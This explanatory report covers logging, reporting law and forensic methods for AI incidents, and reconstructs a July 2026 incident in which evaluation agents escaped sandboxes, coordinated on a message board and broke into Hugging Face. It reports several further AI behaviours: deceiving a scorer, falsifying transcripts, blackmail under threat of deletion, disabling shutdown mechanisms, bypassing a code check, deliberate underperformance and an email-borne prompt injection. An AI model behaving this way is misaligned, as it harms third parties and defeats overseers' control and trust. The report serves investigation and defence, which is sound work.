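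The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, order a company that runs a chatbot on its own general-purpose model to retain all data and documents needed to check its compliance. The Office can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement, but the minimum retention period for logs is six months. Without an early order, the company could already have deleted the logs that would prove or disprove a violation.

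### The unfinished logging standard

Companies had hoped for a technical standard that would turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to describe what AI systems should log and how. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the ISO/IEC standard had reached its final draft, while a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. A project entry from the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, already lists the standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that the international text is complete or nearly so but does not establish that ISO has published it.

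The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gives 14 June 2027 as the European version's publication date. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to apply the European version before the first deadline. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, from the law firm Cooley, cites missing standards as the main reason for the postponement, so another delay would be awkward.

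According to VDE's summary of the draft's section on storage and access, an operator should define who may read, write or delete logs, and should share them with outsiders only if the outsiders can keep them secure and delete them when they are no longer needed. Only logs required for regulatory or legal purposes should go into long-term storage. Read narrowly, this last rule would be poor for assumed breach, because regulations might not require the log later needed to explain an intrusion.

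### Duties to report incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The provider must report once it has established that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives shorter limits of ten days if the system may have caused a death and two days for widespread infringements. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but not Article 73 itself, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

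Under the GDPR, an organisation that discovers a personal data breach must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. This applies to breaches of log archives that contain personal data.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most incidents on the law's list involve physical harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, even without physical harm, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could hardly establish this without transcripts, but the law sets no minimum period for keeping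 them. It does require developers to keep for five years whatever they redact from their published safety documents.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one occurred. Searchable transcripts make this deadline feasible, since Anthropic found its first three break-ins within a day of starting to look.

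All of these deadlines run from the moment an organisation learns of an incident, or decides that one has happened. An operator that never searches its logs may therefore avoid the legal duties and bad publicity that come with finding one. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive not to look by requiring operators to search their logs periodically as well as keep them.

### Does testing before release escape the AI Act?

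In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, a digitalisation expert at the Centre for European Policy, argues that the break-in of July 2026 probably fell outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Article 55(1)(c) requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but Küsters reads it as covering only models already on the market. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so OpenAI had no clear duty to tell the AI Office.

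Küsters's reading seems better for an unreleased model. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models did reach a real company's systems, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An accidental escape fits that definition badly. Küsters's reading would be weaker for an incident that also involved a model already on sale.

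Article 2(8) excludes pre-release testing from the whole Act, not only from its reporting rules, so by the same reasoning the Act would not require a developer to log an internal evaluation or keep the transcripts. Küsters notes that the most demanding tests of a model's abilities, by definition, take place before release. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified services. He wants the Commission to use its code of practice, guidance or a dedicated mechanism to clarify how developers should report incidents that occur during pre-release testing.

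The incidents listed in California's SB 53 can include those involving unreleased models, and the law also requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a break-in that injures nobody may fall outside the law's definition of an incident. For most incidents in internal testing, whether any evidence is kept depends on the developer's own retention policy.

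## Investigating an incident from the records

An investigator has to turn the logs into an account of events that other people can check. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of SP 800-61, NIST's guide to handling security incidents. When the previous edition appeared, most incidents were narrow in scope and organisations usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new edition lists the results that a response should achieve and leaves out detailed instructions, which change too fast for a single document. The fraud company with the 250 altered labels could achieve these results by working in the following order.

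### From preserved evidence to a report

The company should preserve evidence before it repairs anything, because rebuilding a machine destroys the state that an investigator needs to examine. But an intruder who still has access can do more damage in the meantime. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to weigh a quick recovery against a thorough investigation. The company can often limit the damage while preserving some evidence, for instance by disconnecting a machine from the network but leaving it switched on so that the contents of its memory survive.

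Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose collecting evidence from AI systems in order of how quickly it disappears. The order runs from graphics processor memory and the exact text given to the model, through network traffic, serving logs, document stores and agents' traces, to the weights and training data. They concede that recovering anything from a graphics processor is largely an aspiration, so the fraud company would do better to start by suspending the automatic deletion of logs.

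Investigators should hash each copy they take and note who handled it. They should also log their own actions, as Nelson and colleagues recommend. Otherwise someone may later mistake an investigator's login for the intruder's.

The team next decides which systems, dates and questions the investigation will cover. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team that checks only the known targets may underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere. The fraud company should therefore search every dataset that the "label-sync" account could edit, not only shard 17. Readers of the findings also need to know the scope. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The report that METR and Redwood Research published gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both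 ranges exclude May, so the lack of May events in the report is not evidence that none occurred.

Before combining logs, the investigators have to correct for differences between the clocks that timestamped them. The labelling tool recorded the change to the 250 labels at 02:14 on 6 October. Suppose the login server recorded a session on the "label-sync" account from 02:08 to 02:12. By these timestamps, the change came two minutes after the session ended. If the tool's clock was four minutes fast, the change was made at 02:10, during the session.

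Messages between the two machines can settle this. Suppose the server sent the tool a request at 02:30:03.0 by its own clock and received the reply at 02:30:03.6. By the tool's clock, the request arrived at 02:34:05.0 and the reply left at 02:34:05.2. The request can't have arrived before it left, so the tool's clock is at most 4 minutes 2.0 seconds ahead. Nor can the reply, so the tool's clock is at least 4 minutes 1.6 seconds ahead. The change therefore happened at about 02:10, during the session. The difference between the clocks is still uncertain by 0.4 seconds, so the investigators cannot always tell the order of events on the two machines that are less than 0.4 seconds apart. Clocks drift, so the measurement should come from near the time of the incident.

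The investigators can then build a timeline. Each entry needs a source, and ideally a second source that the intruder could not have altered.

| Corrected time | Event | Source | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October, 02:08 | Login to "label-sync" | Login server | Connection in the network provider's log |
| 6 October, 02:10 | Change to 250 labels | Labelling tool | Shard hashes stored elsewhere, before and after |
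| 9 October | Approval of model 4c1e | Model registry | Interview with the team lead |
| 20 October | Payment with the odd code passes | Serving log | The bank's records |

Two logs are not independent if the same program writes both. Checking for this matters even more when investigators suspect a model, because the model may have tampered with the logs. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to do this.

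A timeline can fit several explanations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list poisoned training data, prompt injection, a corrupted document store and a substituted model among the possible causes of an AI incident. Another is that nobody attacked and the model produced a harmful output while working as built. For the fraud company, the possible explanations are an attack, a software fault and an honest correction.

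Suppose the investigators initially think a fault is ten times as likely as an attack. They then find that all 250 altered payments carry the same odd reference code. An attacker who wanted payments with that code to pass would almost certainly leave this pattern, while a fault might leave it once in 1,000 cases. Multiplying the odds of 10 to 1 by 1/1,000 gives 1 to 100, so an attack is now about 100 times as likely as a fault. But an engineer correcting one merchant's wrongly labelled payments would leave the same pattern, so the investigators have to ask the dataset's owner whether the change was a correction.

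They then decide what the company can trust again. Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, and checking restored systems before returning them to service. For shard 17, the company can go back to the last known-good copy. It should replace the password for "label-sync" even without proof of theft, because doing so takes almost no effort.

The report should state a confidence for each claim, since the claims rest on different evidence. It is close to certain that someone changed the labels, but it may be only probable that an outsider did it. The claim that the change caused the fault remains a hypothesis until the company tests it by retraining the model on the old labels. A conclusion that depends on three independent claims, each 90% likely, is only about 73% likely (0.9^3).

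Readers also need to know what conditions the investigators worked under. METR disclosed that its team spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and stated what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names CrowdStrike, a security company, among the outside advisers who validated key findings.

### One incident, three investigators

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's process model, published in August 2026, has four phases: collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. They argue that an investigator's access determines what is possible in each phase. White-box access includes the weights and training data. Grey-box access covers logs, prompts, document stores and tool calls, but not the model itself. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.

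In an invented incident, a financial advice firm uses another company's model as an assistant. Over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction.

| Investigator | What they preserve | What they find | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (white box) | Weights and fine-tuning data, hashed and signed | A link between the steering and poisoned fine-tuning examples | High |
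| Advice firm (grey box) | Document store, logs and tool calls | A suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself; policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator (black box) | Transcripts and the reported version name | The harmful behaviour was systematic, but its cause is unclear | Low |

The regulator has to study a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, and then learns that the provider has already updated the original. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. The firm files a report that combines its own reconstruction with the provider's finding and grades each claim separately.

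The example shows why honest investigators can disagree, but it makes confidence look more dependent on access than it is. If the cause had been an instruction hidden in a client's email, the firm could have found it in the logs, while the provider could have searched the weights for months and found nothing. The provider's "high" grade also seems generous, because a provider may prefer some answers to others, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves describe methods for attributing behaviour to training data as approximate and hard to reproduce. They present the process as a first scaffold that nobody has tested on a collection of real investigations.

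The party first harmed by an incident often cannot get the evidence that best explains it. A firm that depends on someone else's model should therefore negotiate access to that evidence in its contract.

### What investigators of agents need

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three classes. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training data, learning method, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as ambiguous instructions, faulty tools and malicious web pages. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

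When the merchants' assistant released payment 60417, its permission to change payments was a system factor and the misleading invoice was a contextual one. The cognitive error could have been one of observation or one of understanding, and each would need a different fix. The assistant may have overlooked the warning that the bank account was new, or it may have mistaken the invoice's claim of verification for a message from staff.

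Ezell and colleagues want activity logs that cover every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first, so that investigators can tell such causes apart. They also want system documentation with a change log for each version, because a recent update is an obvious possible cause. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering in April 2025, the company suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. Severe incidents may also justify letting investigators run the model, if necessary on the developer's premises.

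Information about tools is easier to forget. Ezell and colleagues ask for the tool's version, its errors and its state (such as the contents of a shopping cart) before, during and after the agent used it. A transcript may omit this state. For instance, a browsing agent's log of screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email with hidden instructions make Copilot reveal private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify the email as a contextual factor and the failure to filter it as a system factor. They could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. Microsoft's fix may be adequate for only one of these possibilities,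 and outsiders cannot check without the reasoning traces and change logs.

### Replaying a run

An investigator who has the model and the context can let the model continue from any point in a run and see whether it repeats the behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on investigating why models misbehave, lists the full message history and a snapshot of the files the agent could use as the minimum requirements. METR's investigators had no access to the model behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face incident, as a reader points out in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

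Replaying an incident with the same model and inputs can still give a different result, because the model chooses words at random and rounding can vary between runs. The provider may also have updated the model or may send the request to a different version, and a website that the agent attacked may no longer exist. An investigator can supply the recorded results of tool calls until the model makes a call that it did not make the first time. Another language model can then invent a plausible result, but this makes the rest of the replay less reliable.

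A single replay provides little evidence. If the model repeats a harmful action in 1% of replays, an investigator needs 299 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Replays from different starting points can show where a run went wrong. Suppose an agent attacks a server at the end of a 200-turn run. Replays from turn 100 end in an attack 5% of the time, and replays from turn 150 end in one 90% of the time. Something between those turns made the attack much more likely. If a single turn made most of the difference, the investigator can find it by repeatedly halving the range, which takes at most eight rounds, or 400 replays at 50 a round.

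The investigator can then edit the context and replay again. In an experiment by Hopman and colleagues, described in the same article, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The prompt included an instruction to consider what the model's situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. This drop is good evidence that the instruction mattered. If removing a passage changes nothing, that is weaker evidence that the passage didn't matter, because another passage may also be enough to cause the behaviour.

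*TracLLM* (2025) automates part of this work by searching the context for the passages that led the model to a wrong answer. An operator with only logs can use this method to trace an injected instruction, but not a fault the model learned in training.

### Tracing poisoned training data

An investigator who has the training data can look for the examples that taught the model a bad behaviour. *Poison Forensics*, published by Shawn Shan and colleagues in 2022, presents a method that starts from one observed failure of an image or malware classifier. The method groups training examples by their effect on the model and discards the groups that the attack does not depend on, until mostly poisoned examples remain.

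*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this approach does not work well for models that complete code. Attackers design poisoned code to look ordinary, so grouping does not separate it from the rest. Other methods need the gradients, which record how each example changed the weights during training, but developers of large models do not usually keep them.

Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer, which needs only the fine-tuning data and one reported bad completion. A language model first summarises the completion's unsafe logic in a structured "fingerprint". A search program then compares the bad code with each function in the dataset and keeps the closest matches. Finally, a language model judges whether each match contains the same unsafe logic. In most tests, they hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. They report consistently high accuracy across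 ten attacks, including two designed to evade the method.

As in a retrospective search, narrowing the search matters because false alarms can outnumber real finds. A reader that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 80,000 clean files would raise 80 false alarms and make at most 20 real finds.

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples. Their method, RepT, found the poison with nearly 100% precision, while gradient-based methods did poorly. But high precision is easier to reach when poison is common, and here one example in 20 was poisoned, compared with about one in 4,000 for Gao and colleagues. With 250 poisoned examples to find, the same 0.1% error rate would give 98% precision. RepT's result may not hold for the much rarer poison that Souly and colleagues used.

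CodeTracer has a different weakness. It finds examples that resemble the bad output, which may not be the ones that caused it. Careless programmers publish unsafe code too, and some of it will match the fingerprint. Gao and colleagues also assume that the user's report is honest and that the model was clean before fine-tuning.

The best way to check whether suspect training data caused a behaviour is to remove the data and train again. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, applies this check to a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. The behaviour arose when OLMo 2, an open model, was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The developers had released checkpoints from before and after this stage, so researchers could compare them and rank the training pairs by how strongly they suspected each one of causing the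 behaviour. They then deleted the 30,000 most suspect pairs, or swapped the preferred and rejected answers within them, and repeated the stage. They also repeated it on the unchanged data for comparison.

An investigator can examine a suspicious fine-tuning job before anyone reports a bad output. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that inspects the dataset, queries the model from before and after the job, and assigns a risk level. Sometimes the data is unavailable because the attacker deleted it or the developer never released it. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides poisoned models for testing whether an investigator can recover a trigger from the weights alone. Recovering a trigger would show that the model has a backdoor, but not which file or person was responsible.

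### Bisecting checkpoints

Saved checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared. Suppose the developer has 64 of them, and the last one shows a known behaviour that persists once it appears. The investigator tests checkpoint 32. If it does not show the behaviour, the behaviour began later, and if it does, the behaviour began at 32 or earlier. Either way, half the candidates remain. Halving them again with each test identifies the first checkpoint with the behaviour in six tests, because 2^6 = 64.

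| Test | Checkpoint | Result | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Clean | 33–64 |
| 2 | 48 | Present | 33–48 |
| 3 | 40 | Clean | 41–48 |
| 4 | 44 | Present | 41–44 |
| 5 | 42 | Present | 41–42 |
| 6 | 41 | Present | 41 |

This method is reliable only if the behaviour persists once it appears. If it had also appeared at checkpoint 20 and faded by 30, the same six tests would still identify checkpoint 41 as the start and miss the earlier episode. Testing every fourth checkpoint as well, if there is time, would probably reveal it. A behaviour that grows gradually has no single starting point, so the investigator has to choose a threshold before looking at the results.

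Each test also has to be reliable. If the behaviour appears in 5% of an affected checkpoint's answers, a test with 20 prompts will miss it 36% of the time (0.95^20). Four of the six tests above are on affected checkpoints, so the chance of getting all four right is 17%. With 100 prompts per test, that chance rises to 98%.

For much rarer behaviour, even 100 prompts are hopeless. Goodfire's *Model Diff Amplification* offers a way to exaggerate the difference between two checkpoints. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. The method continues the change from the earlier checkpoint to the later one in the same direction:

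amplified logit = later logit + α × (later logit − earlier logit)

Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful token from one in 10 million to one in a million. With α = 3, the amplified model produces it about once in 1,000 times, because amplification applies the tenfold increase three more times. Goodfire suggests the method for behaviours that occur as rarely as once in a million samples. An investigator can use it to identify behaviours to look for, but not to measure how often they occur, since the real model may never do what the amplified one does.

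Once the tests have traced the behaviour to checkpoint 41, investigators can use the recorded data order to identify the examples that the model saw after checkpoint 40. These examples may have caused the behaviour, but earlier ones may also have contributed. Rerunning that stretch of training without a suspect shard is a better test of the shard's effect than reading it.

### Letting a model read the logs

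An incident can leave more text than people can read. Ten thousand transcripts of 50,000 tokens each contain 500 million tokens, or about 25,000 hours of reading at an ordinary pace. A language model service that processes 100,000 tokens a second would finish them in under an hour and a half.

A model that reads the logs will make mistakes. If it has to quote a log line for every finding, a simple program can confirm that the line exists. This exposes invented evidence but not a misreading of real evidence. Logs also contain text that the suspect wrote, which can mislead the model reading them, as it misled Anthropic's offline monitor. That text may even contain instructions for the model. The model should therefore work on a copy, without permission to change anything. METR argued in October 2026 that tools for observing AI systems should count as "security-critical infrastructure".

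A commenter on METR's investigation objected that the investigators had relied on a model involved in the incident to analyse the transcripts. If models might cover for one another, a model from a different developer is a safer choice for this work, though it may still miss some of the same things.

A commercial model may also refuse to read the logs. The record of a break-in is full of malicious code and stolen passwords, and a safety filter may not be able to tell an investigator from an attacker. These refusals would be concentrated in the most important parts of the record. The investigator should count a refused transcript as unread, not clean. An operator can prepare by testing its chosen model on an old attack log and by keeping an open-weight model ready on its own machines. Using the local model also avoids sending secrets to another company.

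To check the results, people should sample both the transcripts the model flagged and those it passed. Suppose it flags 400 of the 10,000 transcripts for tampering. Staff read 100 of these, chosen at random, and confirm tampering in 90, which suggests about 360 real cases. They also read 300 of the 9,600 that the model passed and find tampering in three. That 1% rate suggests about 96 missed cases among the 9,600, so the model probably found about 79% of the total.

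That figure is uncertain, mostly because it rests on only three cases. The 95% range for the missed cases runs from about 20 to 280, so the model may have found anywhere from 56% to 95% of the tampering. Staff who checked only the flagged transcripts would have learned that nine in ten flags were correct, but not how much tampering the model had missed. Extra reading time is therefore better spent on the transcripts that the model passed.

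### What logs cannot settle

A log can show that an account copied a file, but not who was using the account or what happened to the copy. With a model, the hardest thing to establish is why it acted. Its chain of thought may give a reason, but Ezell and colleagues note that the chain of thought does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful act misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm. The article lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more benign explanations. In one, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves, but they stopped doing this when researchers made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over the task. In the blackmail experiments, Macar and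 colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the chain of thought had a negligible effect on how often the model went on to blackmail, so an investigator who simply quoted those sentences would have named the wrong cause.

A model's chain of thought is a good source of hypotheses to test about why it acted. The study *Model Incrimination* uses it this way, then changes the environment to see whether each hypothesis predicts what the model does. Nobody knows the model's true motive, so the standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

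In one case, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, to add an automatic code check to a project full of old errors, and the check then blocked the model's work. In 13% of runs, the model found a way around the check instead of fixing the errors, and in its chain of thought it often remarked on how much work fixing them would be. It used fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When the researchers described the situation as someone else's, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had probably not misunderstood the task.

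It was harder to establish whether the model acted against what it believed the user wanted. The researchers let the model choose how broadly a reviewer would check its work. If it were hiding something, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut, but it did not. They treat this as weak evidence because the model may have suspected a test or found the choice confusing.

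Researchers can also disagree about what caused a behaviour. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, an earlier set of case studies, concludes that investigators can sometimes find a simple decisive cause, but that this is much harder in complex settings. It found that ambiguous instructions fully explained why OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a test. A reader disagreed strongly in the comments, citing more detailed experiments in which the consequences described to the model also affected its behaviour.

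METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see what changes, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. An operator usually has to act sooner. The fraud company, for example, may be unable to tell whether its assistant released payment 60417 out of confusion or knowingly disregarded its instructions. A filter that blocks that exact command may be enough only if the assistant was confused, while removing its permission to change payments works in both cases.

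## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, as seen through its logs

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes without direct access to the internet. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they could all install software from Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI ran on its own network, and agents got out of the sandboxes through this shared server.

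Agents used Artifactory to leave one another messages and, from 8 July, to reach the internet. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly. The next day agents used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's dataset processing to start running commands on the company's servers. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, they had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

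About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. For the tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work.

### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later, without knowing whose agents they were or which model they used. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

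OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their incidents by comparing logs. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its own network. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, they learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. Willison (2026) calls this a favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

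Three such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The server's name might have led Hugging Face's staff to OpenAI earlier, but nobody has published when they found the name or whether they recognised it. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and other developers then began searching their own transcripts.

### Three reconstructions

| Investigator | Main records | Period | Most useful for |
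|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions, from logs on a sandbox the agents used, matched with its own platform logs | 9–13 July | What the agents did to Hugging Face |
| METR and Redwood Research | 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts | Mostly 7–13 July | How the agents cooperated and what reasons they wrote |
| OpenAI | Its own system records, security alerts, and transcripts from training and evaluation | 20 April–20 July | How the agents got out and how OpenAI's staff responded |

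The sandbox in the first row belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Agents broke into it on 9 July and used it as a base, so its logs cover two days of preparation that Hugging Face's systems could hardly have recorded. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts as 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Hugging Face grouped the actions into 6,280 clusters.

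Hugging Face used language models to read the log, which it estimated took hours instead of days. The first commercial models it tried refused to read the attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. By the end of July, Hugging Face had published far more than OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, describes a 23-page report.

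The sandbox's log alone would not give a complete count, because some agents also reached Hugging Face by other routes. Matching it with the platform's logs helps only where the platform recorded the action. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes more generally that data may have left even if the reviewed logs contain no bulk extraction. Hugging Face also could not tell from the logs why the agents had attacked it.

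Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to fit. Reassembled, the entries amounted to roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The team also had transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. For technical details of the break-in, it relied partly on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

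OpenAI's report covers the longest period and is the only one of the three that describes OpenAI's decisions. METR did not see it before publication, and checking it was outside METR's remit.

The reconstructions agree well on timing. OpenAI dates the first command on a Hugging Face server to 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and METR dates it to about 16:00. Both used records from OpenAI, so Hugging Face's log is stronger confirmation. Hugging Face collected it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and 44% of the actions in it occurred on 11 July. METR also found that message traffic peaked that day.

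### What the records established

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although some may have done so only briefly.

The agents were fairly well organised. One agent inherited its predecessor's notes, divided the work into projects and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, nine contained work passed down from this agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

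Anyone could post on the board under any name, so investigators could not rely on names to tell who had written a message. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, but METR counted only 429 signed messages, fewer than one in 100. It had to trace each of the others to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Before it could do this properly, METR mistook PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing on the board, for a stage in a joint project. The transcripts showed that it was an agent's name.

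OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, so many of the agents on the board had probably received a task with no honest solution.

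Within hours, agents had worked out what the flags were. But in their chains of thought, they assumed that the scorer, the program that marks the answers, would check their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive it. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

METR and OpenAI differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. It had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 of them as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the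 scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

METR's account is the better supported of the two because it rests on what individual agents wrote as they joined. The evidence is still not strong, since METR's staff had no time to inspect the labels, the two motives overlap heavily, and the 100 agents were not a random sample of the 700. If METR is right, moving the answers somewhere safer would not have removed the main reason for the attack, but telling the agents how OpenAI would score them might have.

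The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and at least one refused to take part. Ethical doubts rarely changed what the others did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

### What was missing

Agents had been leaving messages in Artifactory since May. On 6 July, after the agents had compromised the server, OpenAI replaced it, and told METR that this had erased the messages. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

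OpenAI also reports that it preserved the old server's storage on 5 July. Perhaps the messages disappeared from the working server but survived in the preserved copy. OpenAI's report quotes one from 12 May, so at least some of the content survived. METR may have lacked these messages because nobody gave them to it, not because they no longer existed. OpenAI assured METR that it was not missing any critical step from between 26 June and 6 July, but METR could not check this.

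The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these within its limits of time and computing power. METR therefore estimated them by finding moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example from a website's response, and spacing the actions evenly between those moments.

Suppose an agent's transcript shows 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:10 at entry 140. The method puts entry 120 at 14:05. But if the command at entry 105 took eight minutes, the other 39 steps shared the remaining two minutes, and entry 120 happened at about 14:09.

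METR tested the method by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimating it from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

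This is good enough for an hour-by-hour history of the attack, but not for ordering events within a minute. On 11 July, Hugging Face recorded an average of more than five actions a minute. METR found three agents that seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose technique spread, but it could not rule out that its times were wrong.

The transcripts are incomplete. Some stop early, and agents' containers sometimes reset, which deleted recent entries. METR estimates that resets deleted the records of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. One agent wrote that it saw messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. This was because a reset had removed them from both its context and the log.

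OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory on 13 July and again on 19 July, so they could have edited or deleted messages before then. METR thinks this unlikely, because the agents it saw trying to delete messages failed and most agents had little reason to try. But the transcripts it had end with the runs of 7–13 July, so METR could not see what other agents did on 19 July.

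METR compiled a list of about 110,000 apparently distinct messages from the transcripts, while the board held a little over 70,000 messages and files. METR attributes the excess to double counting and, more often, to messages that agents tried and failed to post. That is probably right, but deletions would also produce an excess. Someone could check for deletions by randomly sampling the messages missing from the board and looking in the transcripts to see whether the server had accepted them.

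### The falsified transcripts

METR's figure of 7% comes from at least 96 transcripts with clear evidence of falsified tool calls, where the transcript records a command or result that differs from what happened. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, such as a command that should have returned one word but returned another.

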